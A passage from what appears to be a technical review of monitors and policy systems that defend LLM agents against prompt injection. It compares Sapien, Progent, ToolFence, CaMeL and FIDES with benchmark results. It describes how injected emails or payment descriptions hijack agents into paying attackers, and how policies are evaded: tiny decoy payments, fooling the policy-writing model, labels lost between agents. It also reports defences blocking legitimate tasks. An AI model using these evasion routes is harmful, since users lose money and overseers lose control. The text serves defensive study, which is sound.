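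Tsai and Bagdasarian describe two limits that a larger test wouldn't remove. A policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and the task requires. The model also can't anticipate actions that depend on information it isn't allowed to read, such as the tasks in a manager's email. The refund has the same problem, because the policy has to permit a payment before anyone has looked up who sent the money, so it can't name Ana as the only permitted recipient.

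### Choosing the tools in advance

A simpler task-dependent check restricts only which tools the agent has. AgentDojo includes one, the tool filter, which *ToolFence* (2026) describes as having two stages. The model first receives the user's request and the full list of tools, and is told to keep only the relevant ones. The task then starts in a fresh conversation with just those tools. For an inbox summary, the model would keep the tool that reads email and drop send_money before reading anything from the attacker.

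In the original AgentDojo experiments, the filter reduced attack success to 7.5%. It did well because many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacks require the agent to send or change something. Two later analyses found similar protection but disagreed about its cost. One is by Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, and the other is by Yu and colleagues, who developed the fixed-rule system NOMOS:

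| | Shavit | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 76, from all four workplaces | 16, banking only |
| Agent's model | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters |
| Attack success without the filter | 45.7% | 46.5% |
| Attack success with the filter | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| Utility without the filter | 67.1% | 79.2% |
| Utility with the filter | 69.7% | 58.3% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the loss of utility to the filter removing tools that legitimate tasks needed. The two analyses used different models and different sets of tasks, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference made the filter reduce utility more in banking.

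Even a newer model often leaves a necessary tool out of its plan. Shavit had GPT-5.2 plan each task from the request and the list of tools, then used the plan as an allowlist. The allowlist blocked 16.2% of legitimate tasks, and at least 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool that the plan omitted.

Always permitting tools that only read the user's own data reduced this to 8.8%. The exemption didn't let more attacks reach a harmful step, because an attacker still needs the agent to send or change something. Shavit didn't extend it to opening web pages, because a web address can carry private data out.

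Choosing checks in advance is harder when tasks are open-ended. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested Progent, a system in which a model writes rules for each request, on the AgentDyn benchmark. Without a defence, two agents completed 46.7% and 36.7% of legitimate tasks, but with Progent each completed less than 7%. Progent had preserved utility on AgentDojo, so a defence that seems to have little effect on utility there may greatly reduce it elsewhere.

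Attack success rates also depend on the age of the agent. Shavit ran a small trial on an undefended GPT-5.2 agent. All 20 injections reached the agent, but none succeeded. The filter's large improvement over an undefended agent therefore applies to older or more easily fooled models. For a newer agent, the filter is mainly useful for limiting what an attacker can do if they get through.

### When the task needs the attacker's tool

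Limiting an agent to the tools its task needs doesn't help if an attack needs only those same tools. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this was true in 17% of AgentDojo's test cases. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill saved in a file needs a tool that sends money, and an attacker can use that tool to steal money.

The measured attack success rates are lower than 17% partly because models don't follow every injection. Tiffany and colleagues removed this effect by assuming that the agent was already hijacked. On AgentDojo, allowlists that a model wrote for each task permitted between 13% and 17% of attacks. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, the researchers designed attacks around the tools each task needed, and the allowlists permitted 68% of them. An attacker who knew about the allowlists would choose attacks like these, so 68% is a better guide to how the allowlists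 would perform against a determined attacker.

Restricting the arguments helps if the request contains them. A policy for "send Ana 40 euros" can name the recipient and amount, but a policy for "refund the person who sent me money last week" can't. The second case is common in AgentDojo, where 61% of the steps in Shavit's plans had no restrictions on their arguments.

Yu and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Progent reduced the attack success rate to 5.6%, or 16 successful attacks. Twelve of these occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't give the account number. Progent's rules for those requests couldn't distinguish the biller's account from the attacker's.

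### Four monitors compared

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared four monitors that check progressively more about each action:

- The tool allowlist checks only which tool the agent wants to use.
- The simple argument checks also examine details such as the recipient or file name.
- The hardened argument checks also catch disguised values, such as a file path that leads outside its apparent folder.
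- The task-bound monitor permits only what the particular task needs, and adds a rule against sending out confidential data.

The researchers first gave each monitor 33 variants of attacks that would have worked without it. They then ran 13 tasks with two small open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 family, using 156 attacks for each combination of model and monitor:

| Monitor | Variants permitted, out of 33 | Attack success, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Attack success, 7-billion-parameter model |
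|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| Tool allowlist | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound | 1 | 1% | 8% |

With the task-bound monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, so attacks rarely succeeded because the monitor blocked them, not because the models resisted. The larger model completed 99% of legitimate tasks both with this monitor and with no monitor. The smaller model improved from 50% to 71% because the monitor also blocked the model's mistakes.

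The simple and hardened checks performed about equally against the real models because the attacks in those tests didn't disguise their arguments. The difference between 18 and 6 permitted variants is a better measure of what hardening adds. An engineer who tested only with standard attacks could easily conclude that hardening was pointless.

The task-bound monitor's permissions for each task matched the list of authorized actions that Aljumaily and colleagues used to decide whether an attack had succeeded. As they acknowledge, the monitor was therefore given the correct policy for all 13 tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a correct policy for each task would be valuable, but it doesn't test whether a person or model could write one for a new request.

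All the attacks that succeeded against the task-bound monitor were on a task that allowed the agent to write a report about pressure readings. The attacker made the agent use the permitted tool and file to write a false report.

### Giving each agent one purpose

If general-purpose agents cause this difficulty, developers could instead build single-purpose agents and choose suitable rules for each. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that ordinary access controls may be enough for agents with a limited purpose, and Tiffany and colleagues agree that fixed policies suit such agents.

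For the inbox assistant, this could mean giving email access and payment access to separate agents. The attacker's email would then reach only the agent without send_money. This separation is reliable and doesn't require a model to write a policy, so developers should use it when the work divides naturally. Fixed rules may also suit some industrial jobs. Engineers can list the permitted values of machine settings in advance, and Aljumaily and colleagues suggest setting numerical limits on them, though they haven't tested this on working equipment.

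But a single purpose can include many tasks. The payment agent has to read the transaction history, and strangers can write the descriptions of payments they send. An injection in one of those descriptions could cause an unwanted payment to a known recipient, which NOMOS's banking rules would permit. A fixed rule is fully adequate only if every action it permits would be acceptable for any request the agent might receive.

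Separate agents also make some useful tasks harder. To pay a bill that arrives by email, the user would have to copy the amount and account number from one agent to the other. The email agent could send these details to the payment agent automatically, but an attacker could then use the same route to supply a false account number.

Each request also has to go to the right agent. A user can easily choose between two agents, but choosing among thirty would be tedious and would remove much of the convenience of an assistant. If a model chooses the agent based on the user's request, it does the same job as the tool filter, except that the tools are already sorted into groups. The filter's main weakness remains, because the right agent for the user's task may also have every tool the attacker needs.

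## Checks written for one task that follow its progress

A list of permitted tools is too loose for the refund, even when a model writes the list for that one request. The list has to include send_money, but it can't name Ana as the recipient because nobody has looked up her payment yet. A hijacked assistant could therefore send any amount to any account.

A person could easily state a tighter rule. The assistant must first list the transactions, and may then make one payment to someone who appears in them as a sender. This policy is called stateful because a monitor has to remember what the assistant has done and what the tools returned to apply it. It is still a safety property in Schneider's sense, because the decision about each call depends only on that call and the steps before it.

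### Sapien's policy language

Tiffany and colleagues, most of them at Google, built Sapien to write and enforce stateful policies. As in Conseca, a model writes the policy from the user's request and the tool documentation, before the agent reads anything from strangers. But Conseca's policies judge each call separately, while a Sapien policy describes whole sequences of calls. Its notation extends regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text:

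| Notation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a . b | a, then b | read_inbox . send_email |
| a + b | Either a or b | read_inbox + read_calendar |
| a* | a any number of times, or not at all | search_web* |
| a ∥ b | Both, with their steps mixed in any order | (read_inbox . send_email) ∥ (search_web . post_msg) |

The last operator suits requests that contain several independent jobs. The agent can switch between the jobs, but within each one it still has to read before it sends.

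A policy can also give a name to a completed call, written with an @ sign, and refer to its result later. An argument in a later call can then have a condition, a short Python function that receives the proposed value and returns true or false. The policy-writing model writes these functions too. The refund policy could look like this:

```
list_transactions@history
  . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(recent_sender),
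               amount=PREDICATE(recent_amount))
```

The function recent_sender searches the saved history and returns true if the proposed recipient sent the user money in the past week. The function recent_amount does the same for the amount.

Suppose an email that the assistant read during an earlier task has hijacked it, and Ana's 40 euros was the only payment to the user last week. The monitor would handle the assistant's calls as follows:

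| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| send_money(attacker, 40) | Refuse | The policy starts with list_transactions |
| list_transactions(past week) | Permit | The monitor saves the result as "history" |
| send_money(attacker, 40) | Refuse | The attacker isn't a sender in the history |
| send_money(Ana, 900) | Refuse | Nobody sent 900 euros |
| send_money(Ana, 40) | Permit | Both conditions hold |
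| send_money(Ana, 40) | Refuse | The policy has no further step |

The monitor uses data that an attacker may have influenced, but only as input to conditions that the model wrote beforehand. A payment description containing the text "all recipients are now approved" would not affect recent_sender.

As with NOMOS's rule about recipients, an attacker could get past recent_sender by sending the user one euro that week. Each condition receives only one argument, so recent_amount would accept 40 euros because Ana had sent that much. The hijacked assistant could then pay Ana's refund to the attacker. The attacker could take only one payment, no larger than the largest the user had received that week, rather than empty the account.

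### Keeping track of progress

Sapien converts each policy into a finite automaton, a set of states connected by the calls that lead from one to the next. The monitor records the current state and the saved results, and blocks any call that has no matching connection.

Sometimes the monitor has to track several possibilities at once. In one of Tiffany and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and to reply to Bob's question. Both jobs start with an inbox search, and the policy doesn't restrict the search words. After the first search, the monitor can't tell which job it was for, so it keeps a record for each. When the agent later proposes to forward a message, the condition that the message is Acme's invoice holds in only one of the records, and the monitor discards the other. The monitor refuses a call only if no remaining record permits it.

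When Sapien refuses a call, it tells the agent which argument failed and includes the condition's code so that the agent can correct itself. The agent also receives the whole policy at the start. A hijacked agent gets the same information, so the policy has to hold against an attacker who has read it.

### Parts of the policy left open

Some requests give almost no information about the steps they require. If the user says "do the tasks on my TODO list" and gives a web address, a policy written in advance would have to permit everything after the agent opened the page. Sapien instead permits only that visit and uses an operator called defer to leave the rest of the policy unspecified. Once the agent has fetched the page, the policy-writing model reads it and writes the missing part to cover the tasks listed there.

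In the paper's example, the two tasks on the list are to forward Acme's invoice and to email Alice a summary of a document. The new policy permits only two calls that change anything, one for each task, and fixes the recipient of each.

This lets outside text influence the policy, which the rest of the design avoids. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the instructions to that page, so its text can be treated as part of the request. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore direct the agent, but they could do so without a prompt injection by adding a task. This argument is reasonable for a private list but weaker for a page that strangers can edit, and the user may not know which kind the agent is reading.

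Other conditions depend on meaning. Python code can check that an email goes to Alice, but not that it faithfully summarizes the document. To check that, a condition can ask a model a yes-or-no question and show it only the document and the proposed email. An injection in the document might cause the model to answer wrongly. But the model's answer can only restrict what the rest of the policy permits, so the attacker could at most change the content of one email to Alice.

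### How many attacks Sapien blocks

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien and their per-task allowlists against the same hijacked agent. They also assumed that the attacker could fool every model that read attacker-controlled text, so they treated every yes-or-no question as answered yes and every hole filled from such text as permitting any call. They counted an attack as blocked only if no sequence of permitted calls could achieve the attacker's goal.

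To decide this, the researchers first checked whether the policy excluded a tool the attack needed. If it didn't, they tried the benchmark's attack sequence, if there was one, and had a hostile agent search for another permitted route. They settled the remaining cases by hand.

| Test | Attacks | Blocked by allowlists | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
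| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

On Toolathlon, where the attacks use tools that the task already needs, Sapien blocked about twice as many attacks as the allowlists did. About a third of the attacks still had a permitted route, mostly because the harm lay in the meaning of text, which no exact rule could judge. The range for the 20-task test is wide partly because each attack counts for 2.5 percentage points.

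### Legitimate steps that Sapien refused

Sapien had little effect on utility. On AgentDojo, agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

The allowlists did slightly better than Sapien on AgentDojo with two of the models, but worse on Toolathlon overall. An allowlist has to permit or block a sensitive tool for the whole task, and the model that writes the list often blocks it. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to do the jobs listed in an email. The allowlist excluded send_email because of the risk of leaking data, and the task failed because the email required a reply. Sapien left that part of the policy undecided at first, then permitted a reply to the sender only.

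When Sapien refused legitimate steps, the policy-writing model had usually guessed wrong about data it couldn't read. One condition required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". In another case, the user asked to change a rent "standing order", which the bank's data recorded as a one-time payment, and the model answering the yes-or-no question rejected the update. Some policies also left out a tool the agent needed for reading.

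Agents often recovered from a refusal in long tasks. On Toolathlon, they resolved 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, they made a permitted call after only 17 of 54 refusals, because Sapien had usually refused the one action the task required, such as updating a payment, and the agent had no other way to do it.

### The time it takes to write a policy

| Average time per task | No policy | Allowlist | Sapien |
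|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range across four models | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Toolathlon, one model | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

Writing the policy takes up most of the added time, while each ordinary check takes less than a millisecond. On Toolathlon, Sapien recovered some of that time because the policy guided the agent. On tasks the agent completed both with and without Sapien, it took about 20% fewer steps with Sapien. A refund is a short task, so the user would notice the delay more. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing templates for similar requests, or letting the agent start while the model writes the later parts of the policy.

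Another way to save time is to write the rules once. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that turns a written manual into rules about the order of calls and their arguments, then reuses them for every task. This suits an organization whose procedures rarely change, but the rules don't draw on the individual request. *CaMeLoT* (2026) combines fixed security rules, such as a requirement that any new password come from a trusted source, with an optional step that extracts further requirements from the user's request. According to the paper, a plan can satisfy every security rule and still fail to do what the user asked.

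### Progent and policies that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model rewrite the policy's rules as the agent learns more. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, with conditions on that tool's arguments. The monitor applies the forbidding rules first and refuses any call that no rule allows.

In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a Slack post summarizing recent messages, so the model expands the policy to allow reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model allows posts only to that account. Then the agent reads an email containing an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

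If the injection also fools the policy-writing model, the model may add send_email to the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* raises this objection to an earlier version of Progent, which relied on two prompts for protection. With the first prompt, a model decides whether a call might require a policy update, without seeing the call's result. The second prompt includes the result and produces a new policy, but it is used only if the model answers yes to the first. An attacker can therefore use the result of that call to influence the new policy, though not the decision to update it.

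The current version adds a check that doesn't depend on a model. Let P be the set of calls that the current policy permits, and P′ the set that the proposed policy would permit. Progent applies the update automatically only if

P′ ⊆ P

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for any call that is in P′ but not in P. If it finds one, the update expands the agent's permissions and needs approval. The permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model.

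How much this protects the user depends on who approves. Shi and colleagues tested several arrangements on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer:

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with careful human review | 0% |

The human review assumed a security-conscious user who would never allow payments to just anyone or add a malicious address, so it shows only what careful approval could achieve. But only 6% of updates were expansions, so users would review far fewer requests than if they approved every action.

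The third arrangement is the best test of the objection, because nothing stopped a fooled model from expanding the policy. Shi and colleagues attacked it with three methods, including injections that told the model to permit the attacker's tools, and attack success rose only slightly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports an independent test with a small open-weight model, in which Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The paper calls this one small data point and does not test stronger, automatically optimized attacks.

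The solver's guarantee helps less with the refund. If the first policy excludes send_money, adding a payment to Ana expands the policy, so the user has to approve the change. If the first policy permits payments to anyone, the attacker's account is already in P. A fooled model could then narrow the policy to allow payments only to the attacker's account, and Progent would accept this update because it only removes permissions.

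Sapien avoids the problem here because the model writes the condition on the recipient before it can read anything from the attacker. Progent is more flexible when a tool result reveals something unexpected, but AutoDojo's tests on open-ended tasks showed that it doesn't always adapt successfully.

### Steps whose need appears late

An agent may need a tool that neither the user nor the policy writer anticipated. For example, a user might ask the agent to reply to an email and attach a file from a cloud drive, but the agent's first plan might include sending the reply and omit the search for the file. *ToolFence* presents a system that can grant the missing permission during the task.

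In ToolFence, a model turns the request into a list of permissions before the task starts. Each permission names a tool, states where its sensitive arguments must come from, and sets how many times the agent may use it. An argument may have to match a value in the request, or a particular field in the result of a named tool. When the agent proposes a call that no permission covers, ToolFence blocks it and sends the proposal to a separate model for review. If this model approves, ToolFence adds a permission for those exact arguments. The agent then has to propose the call again, and ordinary code checks it.

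An experiment with Llama 3.3 70B removed parts of the system one at a time. The attacks came from ASB, a benchmark that includes injections in tool results and in the agent's memory:

| Version | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without new permissions during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |
| Without checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% |
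| A model reviews every call instead | 7.0% | 42.0% |

When the agent could not add permissions, it completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence, and attacks were almost as frequent as when it could add them. Adding permissions was therefore worth the small risk in this test. Most of the security came from checking the arguments.

The risk was greater on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks unfold over many steps. ToolFence reduced attack success there from 76.3% to 29.4% with one model and from 82.1% to 38.3% with another. The attacker can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful action looks necessary for the task. The reviewing model then grants too broad a permission. Progent's updates have the same weakness, although Progent can leave the decision to a person instead of a model.

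### Permissions that end after use

A permission may stop being appropriate soon after the monitor grants it. Once the assistant has refunded Ana, it has no further reason to pay her, but an ordinary allowlist would still include send_money. In the refund policy above, the permission ends after one payment because the sequence contains only one. ToolFence also makes permissions expire by limiting the number of uses.

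*ToolFence* tested these limits with 285 unauthorized calls from a banking benchmark and ASB. Checking the tool, the source of the arguments and the stage of the task still let through 45.24% of the banking calls and 39.80% of the ASB calls. Adding the limit on uses reduced these rates to 5.95% and 0%, and the monitor accepted every legitimate call. The improvement looks large partly because the researchers added repeated calls to the test. The limit stopped 113 calls, but the test didn't measure how often real attackers would try to reuse a permission.

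Counting uses doesn't work for every job, since a programmer may need to edit a file many times before a feature is finished. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, instead ends a permission when the work that justified it is complete. In the main example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to two files:

1. At first it can edit only the first file and run that file's tests.
2. It requests access to the second file. The monitor, called PORTICO, finds a rule that allows this and gives the agent a temporary handle, a token for using that file.
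3. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
4. PORTICO cancels the handle. If the agent tries to use it again, PORTICO refuses.

PORTICO relies on events it can verify, such as the test results, so the agent can't extend its access by claiming that it is still working.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical monitor that never cancelled permissions. Both let the agent finish its work. When the agent later tried to reuse a permission, PORTICO refused in all 10 runs, while the other monitor allowed it in all 10. In six further cases, a model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old permission for a file change, a git operation or a network connection. All six harmful actions succeeded without cancellation, and none did with it. This confirms that the mechanism works, but the tests were small and constructed, so they don't measure how much harm it would prevent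 in practice.

Ending permissions early can also interrupt legitimate work. In 42 pairings of a model with a task from a real software project, agents completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some permissions ended too soon, and some agents didn't ask for new ones. PORTICO also needs a written contract for each task that lists the initial permissions, the possible additions and the events that end them. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long these contracts take to write, and the time needed could be a serious obstacle for a general assistant.

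A limit on uses can fail if the monitor counts incorrectly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each of which could then buy one. The monitor therefore has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in a single step that no other agent can interrupt.

Retries cause a similar problem. Suppose the assistant requests Ana's refund and the bank's reply never arrives. If the assistant tries again, Ana may be paid twice and receive 80 euros, but if it doesn't, she may receive nothing. ToolFence keeps the permission reserved until the result of the first attempt is known. A better solution is possible if the bank can recognize repeated requests. The assistant attaches the same identifier to both attempts, and the bank pays only once.

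### What these checks assume

A policy derived from the request protects the user only if the request is really theirs. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee ran a prompt that the attacker had written, and a policy based on that prompt would have permitted the theft. *ToolFence* reports a similar case from its tests, in which the request itself gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. That one task produced all five of the unauthorized banking calls that passed every check.

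The policy-writing model also has to translate the request correctly. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tests a system that turns each request into a short-lived certificate of permissions. When the researchers supplied correct certificates, their measure of unsafe access fell from 100% to zero. In runs with real models, the agent completed no unsafe actions, but the system still accepted unsafe permissions at rates of 9% to 27%, all for drafts that the agent never carried out. Zhu and Wang conclude that the precision of the certificates is the main remaining problem.

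Finally, the tools have to do what their documentation says. If an attacker can edit a tool's description, the policy-writing model may permit something harmful. ToolFence gives that model only descriptions that the operator has reviewed, even if the agent reads unreviewed ones. In tests with malicious tool descriptions, this restriction and ToolFence's other checks reduced attack success from 38.1% to 6.1% with one model.

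Even with accurate documentation, a condition can't reliably determine what an arbitrary Python program will do. For the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues therefore removed a tool that ran Python code and required Sapien to restrict commands in the terminal. Their results apply best to agents with narrow tools.

Even a narrow, trustworthy tool can return data written by an attacker. If the user asks the assistant to pay a bill saved in a file, the policy can require the account number to match the one in that file. But if an attacker has replaced the number, the monitor will allow the payment, because the policy specifies where to find the number but not who must have written it.

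## Rules based on where data came from

Sapien and Progent rely on a model to work out what each request permits, and the model sometimes gets it wrong. One way to avoid this is to apply the same rule to every request: untrusted data must not decide which consequential actions the agent takes. Consequential actions, such as payments and emails, change something or send information out. To apply the rule, a monitor needs a record of where the data behind each action came from, called its provenance, but doesn't need to know what the user wanted.

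The rule would stop the inbox assistant from paying the attacker during a summary, because an untrusted email led to the payment. It would allow Ana's refund as long as only the user's request led to it.

### Labels

Information-flow control, the technique for tracking where data came from, dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents by giving each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The confidentiality label lists who may read it.

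When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter version of each label. This operation is called a join and has the symbol ⊔:

T ⊔ U = U

{Ana, Ben, Carl} ⊔ {Ben, Carl, Dana} = {Ben, Carl}

A summary of a trusted email and an untrusted one is untrusted, and only people who could read both emails may read it. A more detailed integrity label lists everyone who may have written the data. A monitor could use such labels to block a payment to an account number taken from a file that strangers can edit.

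Two general policies use these labels. One permits a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The other lets a tool send data only to people allowed to read it. The second policy alone wouldn't prevent an injection from triggering an email, but it would limit what the email could reveal.

Labels spread quickly in an ordinary agent. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the system gives the output the join of the labels on everything the model has read. After the agent reads one untrusted email, all its later tool calls count as untrusted, and the monitor blocks the consequential ones.

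### Choosing an action and filling in its arguments

The remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern for this in 2023. One model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a second model that has no tools. The harness stores tool results in variables, which the planning model refers to by name.

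Suppose the user asks the agent to send their latest three emails to a colleague on Slack. The planning model calls read_emails(3), and the harness stores the result as "emails". The model then calls send_message(colleague, emails) without reading the emails. The message contains untrusted text, but the user's request determined the tool and the recipient. The monitor can label the choice of tool and each argument separately, so a policy can require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted message.

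An attacker can still affect the contents. For example, if the user wants a summary, an injected email might make the second model return an empty one.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed this pattern into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describe how it works:

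1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool documentation, and writes a Python program that carries out the task.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and stores each tool result in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. If the program needs something from free text, such as the amount on an emailed bill, it calls the second model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
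4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and carries this record over to any value computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool, a Python function that checks the arguments and their records.

For "refund the person who sent me money last week", a simplified program could look like this:

```
history = list_transactions(days=7)
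payment = latest_incoming(history)
send_money(recipient=payment.sender, amount=payment.amount)
```

The planning model writes all three lines before the interpreter looks up Ana's payment and fills in her account and the 40 euros. An injection in a payment description can't add another transfer, because neither model reads the description. If the user had asked for an inbox summary, the program would contain no call to send_money, and no email could add one.

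The program also takes the recipient and amount from the same payment, so Ana's 40 euros can't go to someone else. An attacker who sent the user one euro after Ana's payment would get back only that euro, and Ana would get nothing.

The policy for send_money is harder to choose. Accepting only recipients named in the user's request blocks this refund. Accepting anyone in the bank's records permits it, but strangers can get into those records by making a payment.

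CaMeL's main guarantee is that untrusted data can't add steps to the program, but the data can still influence which existing steps run. For example, if the program pays a bill today when an email calls it urgent and otherwise waits until Friday, the email's sender can choose between those dates.

### CaMeL's effect on attacks and utility

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was much more secure than the tool filter and two prompt-based defences in the original AgentDojo tests, with a fairly modest loss of utility. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this type reduce utility by up to 30% on AgentDojo.

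Few attacks succeeded there in later tests either, but the share of legitimate tasks completed varied widely. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 legitimate tasks. *APEX* (2026), a paper on another defence, used a recent DeepSeek model and found that CaMeL completed 76.3% of the tasks, compared with 88.7% for an undefended agent. CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.0% to 1.1%. On ASB, where attackers can add their own tools, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, possibly because it trusts tool descriptions.

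The policies cause much of the loss in utility. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL with four recent models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. The agents completed 13 to 17 tasks with the policies off and 4 to 6 with them on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the policies halved CaMeL's utility in the banking workplace.

Some attacks fail only because the agent stops working. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found 5,581 cases in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping.

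On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced utility by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the program was fixed before a tool's result showed that a step was needed. The researchers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to process results it never reads.

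In the AgentDojo-based tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, so the tests could only show the drawbacks of adding CaMeL to that model, not whether it would prevent attacks.

### Where labels get lost

Tracking works only if every part of the system preserves the labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to summarise some job applications and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The main agent put the summary into a plain-text request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the attacker's email to its program.

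Multi-CaMeL passes the instruction and the untrusted values separately, so the receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction. On a version of AgentDojo split among several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent all crossed from one agent to another.

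CaMeL's interpreter can also miss a flow of information. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if their balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that removes the mark never runs, so the interpreter doesn't label the mark as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high. An attacker would need some influence over the program to exploit this.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language to close such gaps and proved its security with a proof checker. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in AgentDojo's banking workplace, with about the same utility as CaMeL without its policies. The proof holds only if the initial labels are right. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises the related concern that CaMeL trusts the user's prompt completely. CaMeL would therefore have accepted the prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

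### FIDES

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues' own system, the planning model chooses one step at a time instead of committing to a whole program in advance, and it can read trusted tool results. FIDES hides a result in a variable only if reading it would make the model's context less trusted. The model may open a hidden variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policies restrict its later actions.

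FIDES can also show the planning model a very small amount of untrusted information. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The second model reads the emails and can answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planning model has the second model extract the details into a variable for the calendar tool. An attacker could cause a false yes, but one bit is too little to contain an instruction.

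The researchers compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and leaving out the restricted answers. The table gives the share of legitimate tasks completed:

| Workplace | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
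| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered some of the utility lost under the policies, except in the travel workplace, where the policies rarely blocked the ordinary agent and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

With the policies on, no attack achieved a harmful goal. AgentDojo counted three attacks as successful, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged them harmless. They had labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the test measures how well the policies work with correct labels, but not how easily an engineer could assign those labels.

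### Checking the source of each argument

A policy can be less strict if it checks where each argument came from rather than everything the agent has read. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) compares the two approaches using the same monitor and GPT-4o agent. The FIDES policy blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. The paper's provenance policy checks whether the user requested this kind of effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source.

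| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| The same, plus the tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
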